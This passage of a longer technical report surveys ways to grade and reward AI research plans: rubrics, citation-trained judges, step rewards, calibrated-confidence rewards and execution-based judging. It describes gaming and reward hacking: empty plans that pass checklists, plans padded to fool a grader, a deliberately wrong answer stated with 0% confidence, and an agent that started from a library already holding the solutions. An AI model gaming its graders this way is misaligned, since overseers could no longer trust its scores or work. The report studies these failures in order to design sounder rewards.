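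Using more reviewers reduces random disagreement. Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals. If two separate panels each have k reviewers, the expected correlation between the panels' average scores is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, the correlation between panels' scores is 0.43 for panels of three and 0.71 for panels of ten. If r is 0, the correlation is 0 for panels of any size. These figures come from the Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes that reviewers score independently. It estimates how closely panels would agree with each other, not whether they would be right.

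### Safeguards for grading AI answers

*Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes a trial at the journal *BMC Psychology* in which reviewers of finished studies saw the background and methods but not the results. A developer could similarly collect questions that researchers have recently answered, withhold the findings, and ask graders to score several plans for answering each question. The developer could then check whether the high-scoring plans resemble the studies that succeeded. The questions would have to be recent or obscure, because otherwise the results might be in a model judge's training data or an expert might remember them.

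The same approach could help with answers that combine a method with an estimate. A rater could score the tutor trial's design before seeing the chatbot's 60% estimate, then score the estimate separately, much as the reviewers in Soderberg and colleagues' study rated the methods before reading the results. A rater who disagrees with the estimate would then be less likely to mark down the design because of it.

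This would not settle how many points a good plan should earn compared with a good verdict. Journals can avoid that question by considering registered reports separately from finished papers. A developer who uses preference pairs can avoid it too by pairing plans only with other plans, but then the reward model would not learn when a plan is better than a verdict.

Graders should also agree on their criteria before they see any answers. For the tutor question, these might include random assignment, a record of how much pupils use the tutor, a supervised exam without AI, and enough schools to detect a meaningful difference. The NIH reviewers' disagreements suggest that graders also need to agree on how many points to deduct for each flaw. For example, they should deduct far more from a plan that lets schools choose whether to use the tutor than from one with an imprecise budget.

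Several people should score each plan before discussing it. Biocompare describes earlier research by Pier and colleagues, which found that discussion increased disagreement between panels. Ten scores from one model judge can't replace scores from ten separate judges, because the model is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

A larger panel also cannot correct an error that all its members share. A panel of ten mathematicians who all believed Erdős's conjecture might have rejected a plan to look for a counterexample more consistently than a panel of three, but it would have been no more likely to recognise the plan's value.

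## Grading research plans with rubrics

Graders can turn the criteria they agree on into a rubric, a list they use to score an answer item by item. An expert could write one by hand for the tutor trial, but training a model takes thousands of questions, each with its own criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had language models extract questions and criteria from published papers, then used this data to train a model to write research plans.

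### Turning papers into questions and criteria

The model Llama 4 Maverick picked out up to three new ideas from each paper. It then wrote a research goal, which describes the problem as it stood before the paper's authors solved it, including any constraints they faced. It also wrote 15 criteria that a valid plan must meet and a summary of the authors' solution. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, cut the criteria to the best ten and chose one goal per paper. Machine-learning papers supplied 6,872 goals for training and 685 for testing, and the researchers built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects.

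One goal is to improve the documentation that language models read before using a software tool. Some of its criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others cover points the goal leaves out, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

Seven guidelines apply to every goal. A plan should address the whole criterion, give specific details, overlook no serious flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and be consistent. For each criterion, the grader lists the guidelines that the relevant part of the plan breaks. The plan meets the criterion only if that list is empty. A plan should therefore get no credit for merely saying that it is "fully automated".

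### How the model learns from its own grades

The grader is a copy of Qwen3-30B, the model in training, which the researchers froze so that its standards would stay the same. The grader gets the criteria and the authors' solution, while the copy that writes the plans gets only the goal, so the grader's scores can help that copy improve. Checking a plan against a list of criteria is also easier than writing a good plan. The grader was too lenient at first, so the researchers prompted it to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring.

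A plan's reward is

(criteria met / total criteria) − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required format, and 0 otherwise. A 700-word plan that meets six of ten criteria earns 0.6, while an 800-word plan meeting the same six earns −0.4. Without a length limit, plans grew much longer during training, because a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion.

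For each goal, the model writes eight plans, and the training method compares each plan's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four plans earn 0.3 and four earn 0.5, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The better plans have an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1, so training makes the model more likely to write plans like the better four. Goel and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its starting behaviour. In tests on a smaller model, leaving it out raised the share of criteria met from 23.3% to 29.7%.

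Each part of the rubric helped on its own. The smaller model met 12.0% of criteria before training, 20.9% after training with only the general guidelines, and 19.8% after training with only the goal's own criteria. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the summaries of the authors' solutions, it met 3.4%. It copied the summaries' style and began to miss requirements that the goal stated outright.

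### What experts thought of the plans

To test whether higher scores meant better plans, the researchers asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans that the larger model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, plus or minus 5.3 points. They judged 84% of the criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan.

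| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Every goal in this study called for a plan, so the experts compared plans only with other plans and could not choose a verdict. The results show that people can grade plans and that a model can learn to write plans they prefer, but not that people would rate a plan as highly as a verdict.

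The trained model's plans were also harder to carry out, so a head teacher might reasonably prefer a simpler one. In the earlier formula for a plan's worth, experts expected training to raise both q, the chance of reaching the right conclusion, and c, the cost of getting there. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was poor at judging cost and effort.

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice. They may have agreed that training helped without agreeing on which plans it improved. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, all three would still choose it for about 34 goals in 100 (0.7³) and reject it for about three (0.3³).

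Model judges matched the experts only roughly. The majority view of three stronger models agreed with the experts' majority 69% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The models were also much stricter. When most experts thought a plan met a criterion, each model agreed less than half the time. This matters because the evidence for other fields comes from model judges alone. By their scores, training improved plans by a relative 12% to 22% across the three sets of papers. Mathematics had the lowest scores of the eight preprint subjects, with the model trained on preprints meeting 17.9% of criteria, up from 14.3%.

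The 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of the much larger Grok 4 for 59.6% of goals.

### Earning marks by repeating the question

If a question and its criteria come from the same text, a model can score well by paraphrasing the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *PaperGym* by showing a model each question with its criteria and asking which criteria it could infer from the question alone. In Goel and colleagues' data, it could infer 31% of the criteria for machine-learning papers and 34% for preprints.

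To solve this, they have a model write the question from a paper's aim and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. The model then drafts one list of criteria from the question alone and another with access to the reference answer, merges them, and keeps the ten most important. A model could infer only 3.7% of the criteria in the resulting set of 20,000 questions.

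For the tutor question, anyone could infer the criterion "The plan measures how well pupils work unaided", and a chatbot could try to satisfy it by promising to "measure pupils' unaided work". The criterion "The exam takes place some months after access ends" is harder to guess. But an obvious criterion can still be essential, because a trial that never tests pupils without AI can't answer the question. A rubric could keep such a criterion but require details, such as who supervises the exam.

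Wang and colleagues also use the rubric twice in training. First, one copy of the model writes a plan without seeing the rubric, while a second copy sees it. The first copy learns to make its next-word predictions more like the second's, so it gets guidance throughout the plan instead of a single score at the end. The researchers then use the rubric to train the model with rewards, much as Goel and colleagues do.

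Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score across five tests from 33.7 to 38.6. Wang and colleagues also compared training datasets using a smaller model. Another language model chose the best of three plans, and the model trained on PaperGym won 58.1% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the same model trained on a rival dataset and 13.7% for the untrained model. The researchers did not ask human experts to compare the plans. PaperGym has better safeguards against paraphrase than Goel and colleagues' data, but weaker evidence that people would find the resulting plans more useful.

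An open problem presents another difficulty, since no paper exists from which to extract the solution. One of Wang and colleagues' tests suggests that this may not matter much. They trained a small model, using only the rubric-guided stage, with different sets of criteria:

| Criteria used in training | Score for method | Score for experimental design |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| Written from the question alone | 13.2 | 10.2 |
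| Written with the reference answer in view | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| Both, merged and ranked | 14.2 | 10.5 |

Criteria written from the question alone brought most of the improvement, and a developer could write those for the tutor question today.

They might even be fairer. Criteria from a published solution can introduce outcome bias by favouring the approach that happened to work over plans that were equally sensible at the time.

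### Learning from what researchers value

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of a written rubric as a measure of the research community's judgment. They formed 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The largest version they discuss in detail got 82.7% of test pairs right, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4. A prediction counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the papers was reversed. Although trained on citations, the model also identified the paper with better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference.

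A smaller version of the judge then trained another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. Scientific Thinker wrote several follow-up ideas for each paper. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time.

Citations measure influence rather than soundness, so a badly designed trial of AI tutors might attract many of them because the subject is fashionable. The judge was also trained mainly on titles and abstracts. Abstracts usually report findings, so the judge might favour a proposal that sounds as though it already has results. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposed ideas, and suggest that future work could assess whether the designs are feasible.

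Researchers also differ in what they find promising. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) tests judges adapted to individual researchers. Seven researchers each supplied 15 comparisons for the judge to learn from and ten more to check its predictions.

Human preferences can also shape the criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* trains a model to write a rubric for each query, using a reward that depends partly on which of two reports human annotators preferred. If annotators undervalue answers without a conclusion, the rubrics could acquire the same bias. But a written criterion is easier to inspect than a reward model's single score. A developer who found "states a clear conclusion" in the rubric for an open problem could remove that criterion.

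### Rubrics that give credit for not concluding yet

A rubric gives no credit for caution unless one of its items covers it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 66.0 on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions graded with rubrics, while Kimi K2.6 scored 73.2. Claude declined to answer some questions because it judged that it had too little information, and each refusal scored zero.

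Medical rubrics are more accommodating of answers that don't give a verdict. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health, has seven themes. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), one is whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them, and another is whether it expresses uncertainty appropriately when the case is ambiguous or the evidence is weak. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the points available.

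In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses 610 of the conversations, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 all scored about 62%, and about 41% on a harder subset. These totals do not show how many points the models lost for answering too soon. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that a medical model trained to ask questions before deciding scored 65.1 on the full test, ahead of GPT-5.2's 63.3. The model improved on its previous version especially in seeking and using context. Physicians who apply the criteria disagree more often when information is missing, but no more often when a case is truly ambiguous, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

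Another medical rubric comes closer to rewarding a method. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 points out of 5 for a generic hedge, such as advice to see a doctor. An answer that names the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing X-ray, gets 3. To get 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is probable or possible and explain the main sources of uncertainty. Where relevant, it must also propose a proportionate next step to reduce the uncertainty, or explain why nobody can resolve it yet. By this standard, the abstention about AI tutors would get about 3, since it gives a reason nobody knows. The method answer supplies the next step, but to get 5 it would also need to include what existing studies have established.

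Patients may welcome a delayed answer too. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) let ten people ask about their own symptoms. One chatbot answered at once and another first asked questions for at least four turns. Eight people preferred the second. In a later version, the chatbot asked its questions in one column and showed its best answer so far in another. In a blinded comparison, 130 people found this version more helpful than an ordinary chatbot but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The layout may explain part of the result. In an intermediate study, only one person in ten answered the chatbot's questions directly, because long replies hid them. Readers could miss a plan at the end of a long reply in the same way.

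*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), by a team at Google, includes a 25-item rubric for tutoring. The tutor gets credit under one item for not giving away answers too quickly, and under another for not withholding information unproductively. Both items would also suit a rubric for answers that offer a method. With the second, a grader could mark down a chatbot that proposes a trial when it could report the results of an existing one.

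For that evaluation, 189 educators role-played students, and 206 experts later read the conversations. The role-players found Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals. The experts ranked Gemini first, and many comments praised it for guiding students instead of handing over answers. One educator wrote of ChatGPT, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it". Google's earlier *LearnLM* (2024) found a similar pattern. Reviewers preferred its tutoring model to three rivals, but the people who had role-played students had no substantial preference between it and two of those rivals.

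This supports the possibility that people who judge advice given to someone else mind a missing answer less than the person who asked does. The evidence is limited because Google was testing its own models and teachers played the students. The tutors also withheld answers they knew, whereas a chatbot that can't say whether daily tutoring does harm has no answer to withhold. Raters who give a tutor credit for restraint might not give that chatbot the same credit.

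*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) asks whether a tutor reveals the answer and whether the student's next step is clear. Graders of answers that offer a method could use the second question almost unchanged, but they would still have to check that higher scores bring real benefits. *LearnLM* acknowledges that it is unclear how well its rubric scores translate into learning, and *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes how optimising a measure of good teaching can make a model's tutoring worse.

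### A rubric for the tutor question

A short rubric for the head teacher's question could have four items, each worth up to two points.

| Item | One point | Two points |
|---|---|---|
| What would change the conclusion | Names the missing evidence | Also states which results would mean yes and which would mean no |
| Feasibility | Says what someone would do, with whom and for how long | Also shows that the study is large enough to give an answer |
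| Rival explanations | Prevents schools or pupils from choosing who uses the tutor | Also accounts for low use and unequal practice time |
| Provisional probability | Gives a number | Also gives the main reason for it |

The six sample answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Change | Feasibility | Rivals | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
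| Abstention | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method answer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Combined answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The combined answer wins because it gives a 60% chance of harm and a reason for it. It loses a point on ruling out rival explanations because its shorter plan does not log use or give the other schools equal practice time. Adding the 60% estimate and its reason to the longer plan would bring the total to seven.

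The missing eighth point is for showing that 120 schools are enough. Suppose that 100 pupils in each school take the exam and that differences between schools account for 15% of the variation in scores. With J schools, n pupils in each, and ρ for the share of variation between schools, the standard error of the difference in scores is

√[(4/J) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)]

This is about 0.073 standard deviations, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate. If daily use made no difference, the whole interval would lie above the −0.1 threshold only 28% of the time, so the trial would usually fail to settle the question after two years of work.

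Collecting pupils' scores from before the trial would help. If these explained three quarters of the variation both within and between schools, the interval would extend only 0.07 either side, and the chance of a clear answer would rise to 79%. Neither plan mentions earlier scores, so each gets only one point for feasibility. Few raters would notice the omission without a rubric item about it.

The verdict scored zero because the rubric gives points mainly for planning, just as an answer key gives points only for a conclusion. The score doesn't show that the verdict is worthless. If a good study had already settled the question, the best answer would be a correct verdict that cited it, yet this rubric would still score that answer below a plan for an unnecessary trial. Developers should therefore use such a rubric only for open problems, and even then, how much each item should count depends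 on who is asking.

### How an empty plan could pass

A plan can mention everything in the rubric and still be useless:

> Researchers should run a rigorous, large-scale randomised trial that follows pupils over the long term and controls for all other factors. The trial would be practical and affordable. If it shows that AI tutors weaken pupils' unaided work, the answer is yes, and otherwise it is no. At present, the chance of harm is 50%.

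A model trained on a checklist of whether each of the four items is present would learn to write empty plans. A grader using only that checklist could give this plan four out of four, while the much better method answer would get three because it has no probability.

The two-point scale reverses the order. The empty plan gets three points out of eight: one for naming the missing evidence, one for randomisation and one for its unexplained 50%. It misses the second point for what would change the conclusion because it repeats the question instead of giving a measurable result. It gets nothing for feasibility because it specifies no number of schools or length of time. "Controls for all other factors" earns nothing because it does not name low use or practice time.

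Three points could still be too many, because training can encourage the empty plan as strongly as a perfect one. Suppose a model writes eight answers to the tutor question, seven of them verdicts that score zero and one of them the empty plan. The formula for advantage gives the empty plan √7, or about 2.6. If the eighth answer were instead a perfect plan with eight points, it would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of its lead.

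A minimum score would prevent this. If answers with fewer than four points earned no reward, all eight answers in the first group would receive equal rewards, and the model would learn nothing from them. A good plan in a group of verdicts would still get the full advantage. But a model that can write only weak plans would get no help in improving them, so a developer might need to introduce the minimum gradually.

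A grader could also replace "AI tutors" with "school uniforms" and "unaided work" with "attendance". The empty plan would make just as much sense, which shows that the chatbot did not think about tutors. The method answer would no longer make sense, because its exercises, log of use and exam without AI are specific to the original question.

Demanding details can also encourage a model to add unnecessary ones. Late in Goel and colleagues' training, plans began to include superfluous details, which may have fooled the grader. The model's grades for its own plans kept rising, but after about 120 steps Claude Sonnet 4's grades for them stopped improving. The researchers used the version from step 100. In a plan for the tutor trial, a model might add brain scans, parent interviews and schools in 14 countries. The word limit discourages some of this, and a stronger grader can catch more. The feasibility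 item could also deduct a point for any expensive step that would not help answer the question.

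## Rewarding steps, calibrated confidence and later results

Developers can score a plan against a rubric before anyone has tried it. They can also reward each step of a model's reasoning, reward the model for stating its confidence honestly, or carry out its plan and reward the results. Rewards for steps and for honest confidence usually depend on a known answer, which an open problem lacks. Carrying out the plan can supply the answer, but it is slow and expensive.

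### Scoring each step

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward depends on the steps used to reach it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. An outcome reward would give one model's solution full marks because its answer, 12, was correct, even though its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

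To train a reward model for steps, the researchers had annotators label the model's solutions. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels.

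The table compares three ways of training. In each case, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and a reward model helped choose one. The last column covers only problems where the final answer was right.

| What the training rewarded | Wrong final answer | Right answer with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| High scores from a reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
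| High scores from a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Step rewards affected the reasoning more than the answers. The model in the last row also had an advantage because it first learned to imitate human-written solutions. The figures for faulty steps are rough because they depend on how mistakes are counted. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and rise to 22.8% if one were enough.

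The reward model in the middle row was trained only on final answers, yet its scores agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. If so, a grader could learn what sound steps look like from solved problems and look for them in unsolved ones. But the researchers warn that this may be specific to maths, where faulty steps rarely lead to the right answer. By contrast, a badly designed trial of AI tutors could easily reach the right conclusion by luck.

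Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with a much larger dataset, PRM800K. Human experts labelled every step, a method that *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as accurate but costly and hard to scale. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman's team with being the first to show that checking steps independently improves mathematical reasoning.

Later researchers replaced the experts with a calculation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the reward for step k as

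r_k = P(correct final answer | question, steps 1 to k)

A program can estimate this by having a model finish the solution many times from the same point. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts succeed from the third step, but only 4 of 16 succeed from the fourth. The reward falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the fourth step is probably a mistake. PRIME, a newer method, needs no separate step labels but still needs labels for final answers, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Both methods therefore derive their step rewards from final outcomes. A developer could have a model finish an argument about AI tutors 16 times, but nobody could count how many attempts reached a correct conclusion.

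### Where step rewards stand now

Step rewards have not become a standard part of training. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from outcome rewards alone. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its early reasoning models, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* infers from OpenAI's published research that the company probably used step rewards as well as outcome rewards.

Step-level reward models often fail on maths harder than the standard school and competition problem sets. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they do worse than an ordinary language model prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit flaws in these reward models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable if the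 reward model favours steps that merely look plausible.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls step rewards necessary in medicine, finance and science, where checking a result can be slow or expensive. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) proposes one way to reward the process, but acknowledges that it may not transfer to fully open-ended tasks with no ground truth.

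Labelling rules written for solved problems can also penalize sound steps on open ones. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step rewards beyond maths, instructs labellers to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. A chatbot that correctly warned that 120 schools are too few for the tutor trial could lose credit under this rule, because checking the warning takes a formula and several assumptions about pupils' scores. Another rule is more helpful because it accepts a step that leads in the wrong direction, as long as the approach was logical.

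A step in a research plan also differs from a step in an argument. "Randomly choose half of 120 schools" is an instruction, so it can be wise or foolish but not true or false. *BioPRM* (2026) comes closest to grading such steps. It judges each step of a biological protocol, a set of instructions for laboratory work, as well as the whole protocol. But laboratory protocols usually describe procedures that already work, whereas nobody has yet run the tutor trial.

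Part of Uesato and colleagues' definition of a mistake would still suit a trial design. If a plan lets schools choose whether to use the tutor, no later step can fully repair the comparison, so an expert could mark that step as a major mistake today. A shortage of schools is harder to label, because collecting pupils' earlier scores in a later step could make up for it. Experts would have to write these labels, since the automatic method needs the final answer.

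### Rewarding honest confidence

A combined answer is useful only if its probability is stated honestly. A scoring rule gives a stated probability a numerical score once the truth is known. The rule is proper if people get the best average score by stating the probability they believe.

The Brier score, which Chang and colleagues used to score their forecasters, is a proper scoring rule. For an answer with stated confidence q, it is

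(c − q)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. (The forecasters' version counted both possible outcomes, so its scores were twice as large.) If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. A chatbot that is 60% sure would average 0.24 if it said 60% and 0.33 if it said 90%.

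Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this score with an ordinary reward for being right:

reward = c − (c − q)²

For a conclusion with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

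Honesty earns p² on average, so a model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, this trick earns 0, while an honest answer with 60% confidence averages 0.36. Damani and colleagues prove that the trick never pays off when the combined reward uses the Brier score, but it can with some other proper scoring rules. For example, if the reward replaced the Brier penalty with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the honest 60% answer would average about −0.07, and the model would score higher by being wrong on purpose.

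They tested the reward on a small language model, using questions whose answers depend on facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Calibration error measures the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The table also gives averages for six other sets of questions, on subjects such as maths, science and general knowledge.

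| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Instructing the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

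The last column matters more for open problems, which can't be in the training data because they have no answer key. The error in that column was still 0.21, an average gap of 21 percentage points. Damani and colleagues also found that a model might express high confidence in several contradictory answers. A developer could train on forecasting questions that events will settle within months, which probably resemble open problems more than school maths does.

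A clear advantage of this reward over human ratings is that it doesn't favor unjustified confidence, whereas Price and Stone found that people tend to prefer advisers who give extreme probabilities. It could still reward evasion if the grader accepts vague conclusions. For example, "The effects of AI tutors vary from pupil to pupil", stated with 99% confidence, would earn about 0.98. The grader therefore has to set a specific question in advance, such as whether daily use lowers scores by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

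The combined answer about AI tutors would earn an average reward of 0.36 if its 60% confidence is accurate, and deleting the conclusion would lower this to 0. This is better than giving partial credit for abstaining, which can raise an answer's reward when it deletes a useful provisional conclusion. But the plan adds nothing to the reward. An answer that offers only a method earns 0 because it has no conclusion to score, so even an excellent trial design would get the same reward as a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

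A developer could add a separate reward for the plan, perhaps based on a rubric. A method answer would then receive the plan's reward, and a combined answer would receive that reward plus p². If the model has a 20% chance of choosing the best of five teaching methods, its provisional conclusion adds 0.04, so the combined answer's reward would depend mostly on the quality of the plan.

### What happens when experts carry out the plans

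The most direct way to judge a plan is to try it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways to prompt language models. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from their preferred topics, without saying whether it came from a human expert or an AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

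An earlier group of experts had scored the same ideas on paper. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On paper, the AI ideas scored higher on every measure. After the 43 projects they scored lower, though with so few projects these differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell further, and that difference was statistically significant on all four measures. For most measures, an idea's score on paper was a poor guide to its later score.

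Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the proposed method would work. They rarely discussed the design of the experiments and almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and high computing requirements. They were excited about one AI idea partly because it proposed having native speakers of different languages judge a model's output. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas did not change the main result.

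Raters can therefore give a plan too much credit. But the experts in this study never compared a plan with a verdict, so even if they overrated the AI plans, they might still have preferred a verdict.

The later scores are also an imperfect measure of a plan's worth. Si and colleagues note that reviewers of the finished projects often relied heavily on whether the method had improved performance. A sensible idea can fail, and outcome bias may make it look worse than it was. A model trained on these scores might also propose safe ideas that produce positive results instead of tests that would settle a question. To avoid this, a developer could follow the principle behind registered reports and reward a plan for giving a clear answer, whatever the answer is.

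Paying the researchers and reviewers costs about $2,850 per project, not including computing. At that rate, carrying out eight plans for each of Goel and colleagues' 6,872 machine-learning goals would cost about $157 million.

Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past research to predict which ideas will work, then using its predictions as rewards. This would take far fewer resources, but it would again mean judging plans without carrying them out.

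### Rewarding an agent that does the work

Rewarding a plan for its later results takes far fewer resources if the AI system can carry out the plan itself. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a model called Faraday on tasks that each take up to an hour. Faraday receives a scientific paper with one figure blacked out and has to reproduce it. It directs a much larger coding agent, which writes most of the programs. Most of the original experiments are too big to run in an hour on a fraction of one graphics chip, so Faraday has to design a smaller version that still tests the paper's claim.

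The researchers made 310 of these tasks from 100 papers. For each one, a language model wrote a rubric without seeing the figure. A coding agent then judged the work for up to ten minutes, and could inspect and rerun the code and compare the new figure with the original. It scored the match between the figures, the support for the paper's claim, the faithfulness of the experiment, the use of computing time and Faraday's scientific integrity. It also divided the credit among Faraday's turns, which is a form of step reward based on work the judge could examine.

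Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of new tasks from other sciences. One task was to reproduce a figure about an agent that learns skills in a game and transfers them to new problems. Faraday had its agent learn the skills. Claude's best attempt used a program that started with a library already containing the solutions. A grader who read only the two plans might have missed this shortcut, but the judge could find it in the code.

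These percentages make the judge's scores look more certain than they are. Falck and colleagues compared its rankings with those of human experts on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Agreement was only 0.19 between the judge and the experts, and 0.30 among the experts. These tasks were unusually contentious because the researchers had chosen ones on which two versions of the judge disagreed. In another comparison, people preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had picked cases in which the judge had rated Faraday's work much higher.

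Every training task also had a known result, since the judge could see the original figure. To get closer to original research, Falck and colleagues made 20 new tasks by changing the data or the claim in existing papers. The judge scored Faraday above GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. Nobody had checked the judge against human experts on such tasks, so this is only preliminary evidence that the approach works when there is no known answer to compare against.

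### Paying for the diagnosis but not the plan

Medicine offers another way to reward investigation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. A doctor or AI system starts with a short description of a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file reveals a finding only when asked for it. If a test result isn't in the file, the model invents one that fits the case.

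Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. The simulation also adds up the cost of the tests and charges $300 for each visit. Nobody scores the questions or the choice of tests directly, so a good investigation improves the result only by leading to a correct diagnosis or a lower total cost.

Microsoft's system for these cases, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, another chooses the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The panel therefore produces something like a combined answer at every stage, and then acts on it. The 2025 version reached 79.9% accuracy at a cost of $2,397 per case. The underlying model, OpenAI's o3, reached 78.6% on its own, at $7,850 per case.

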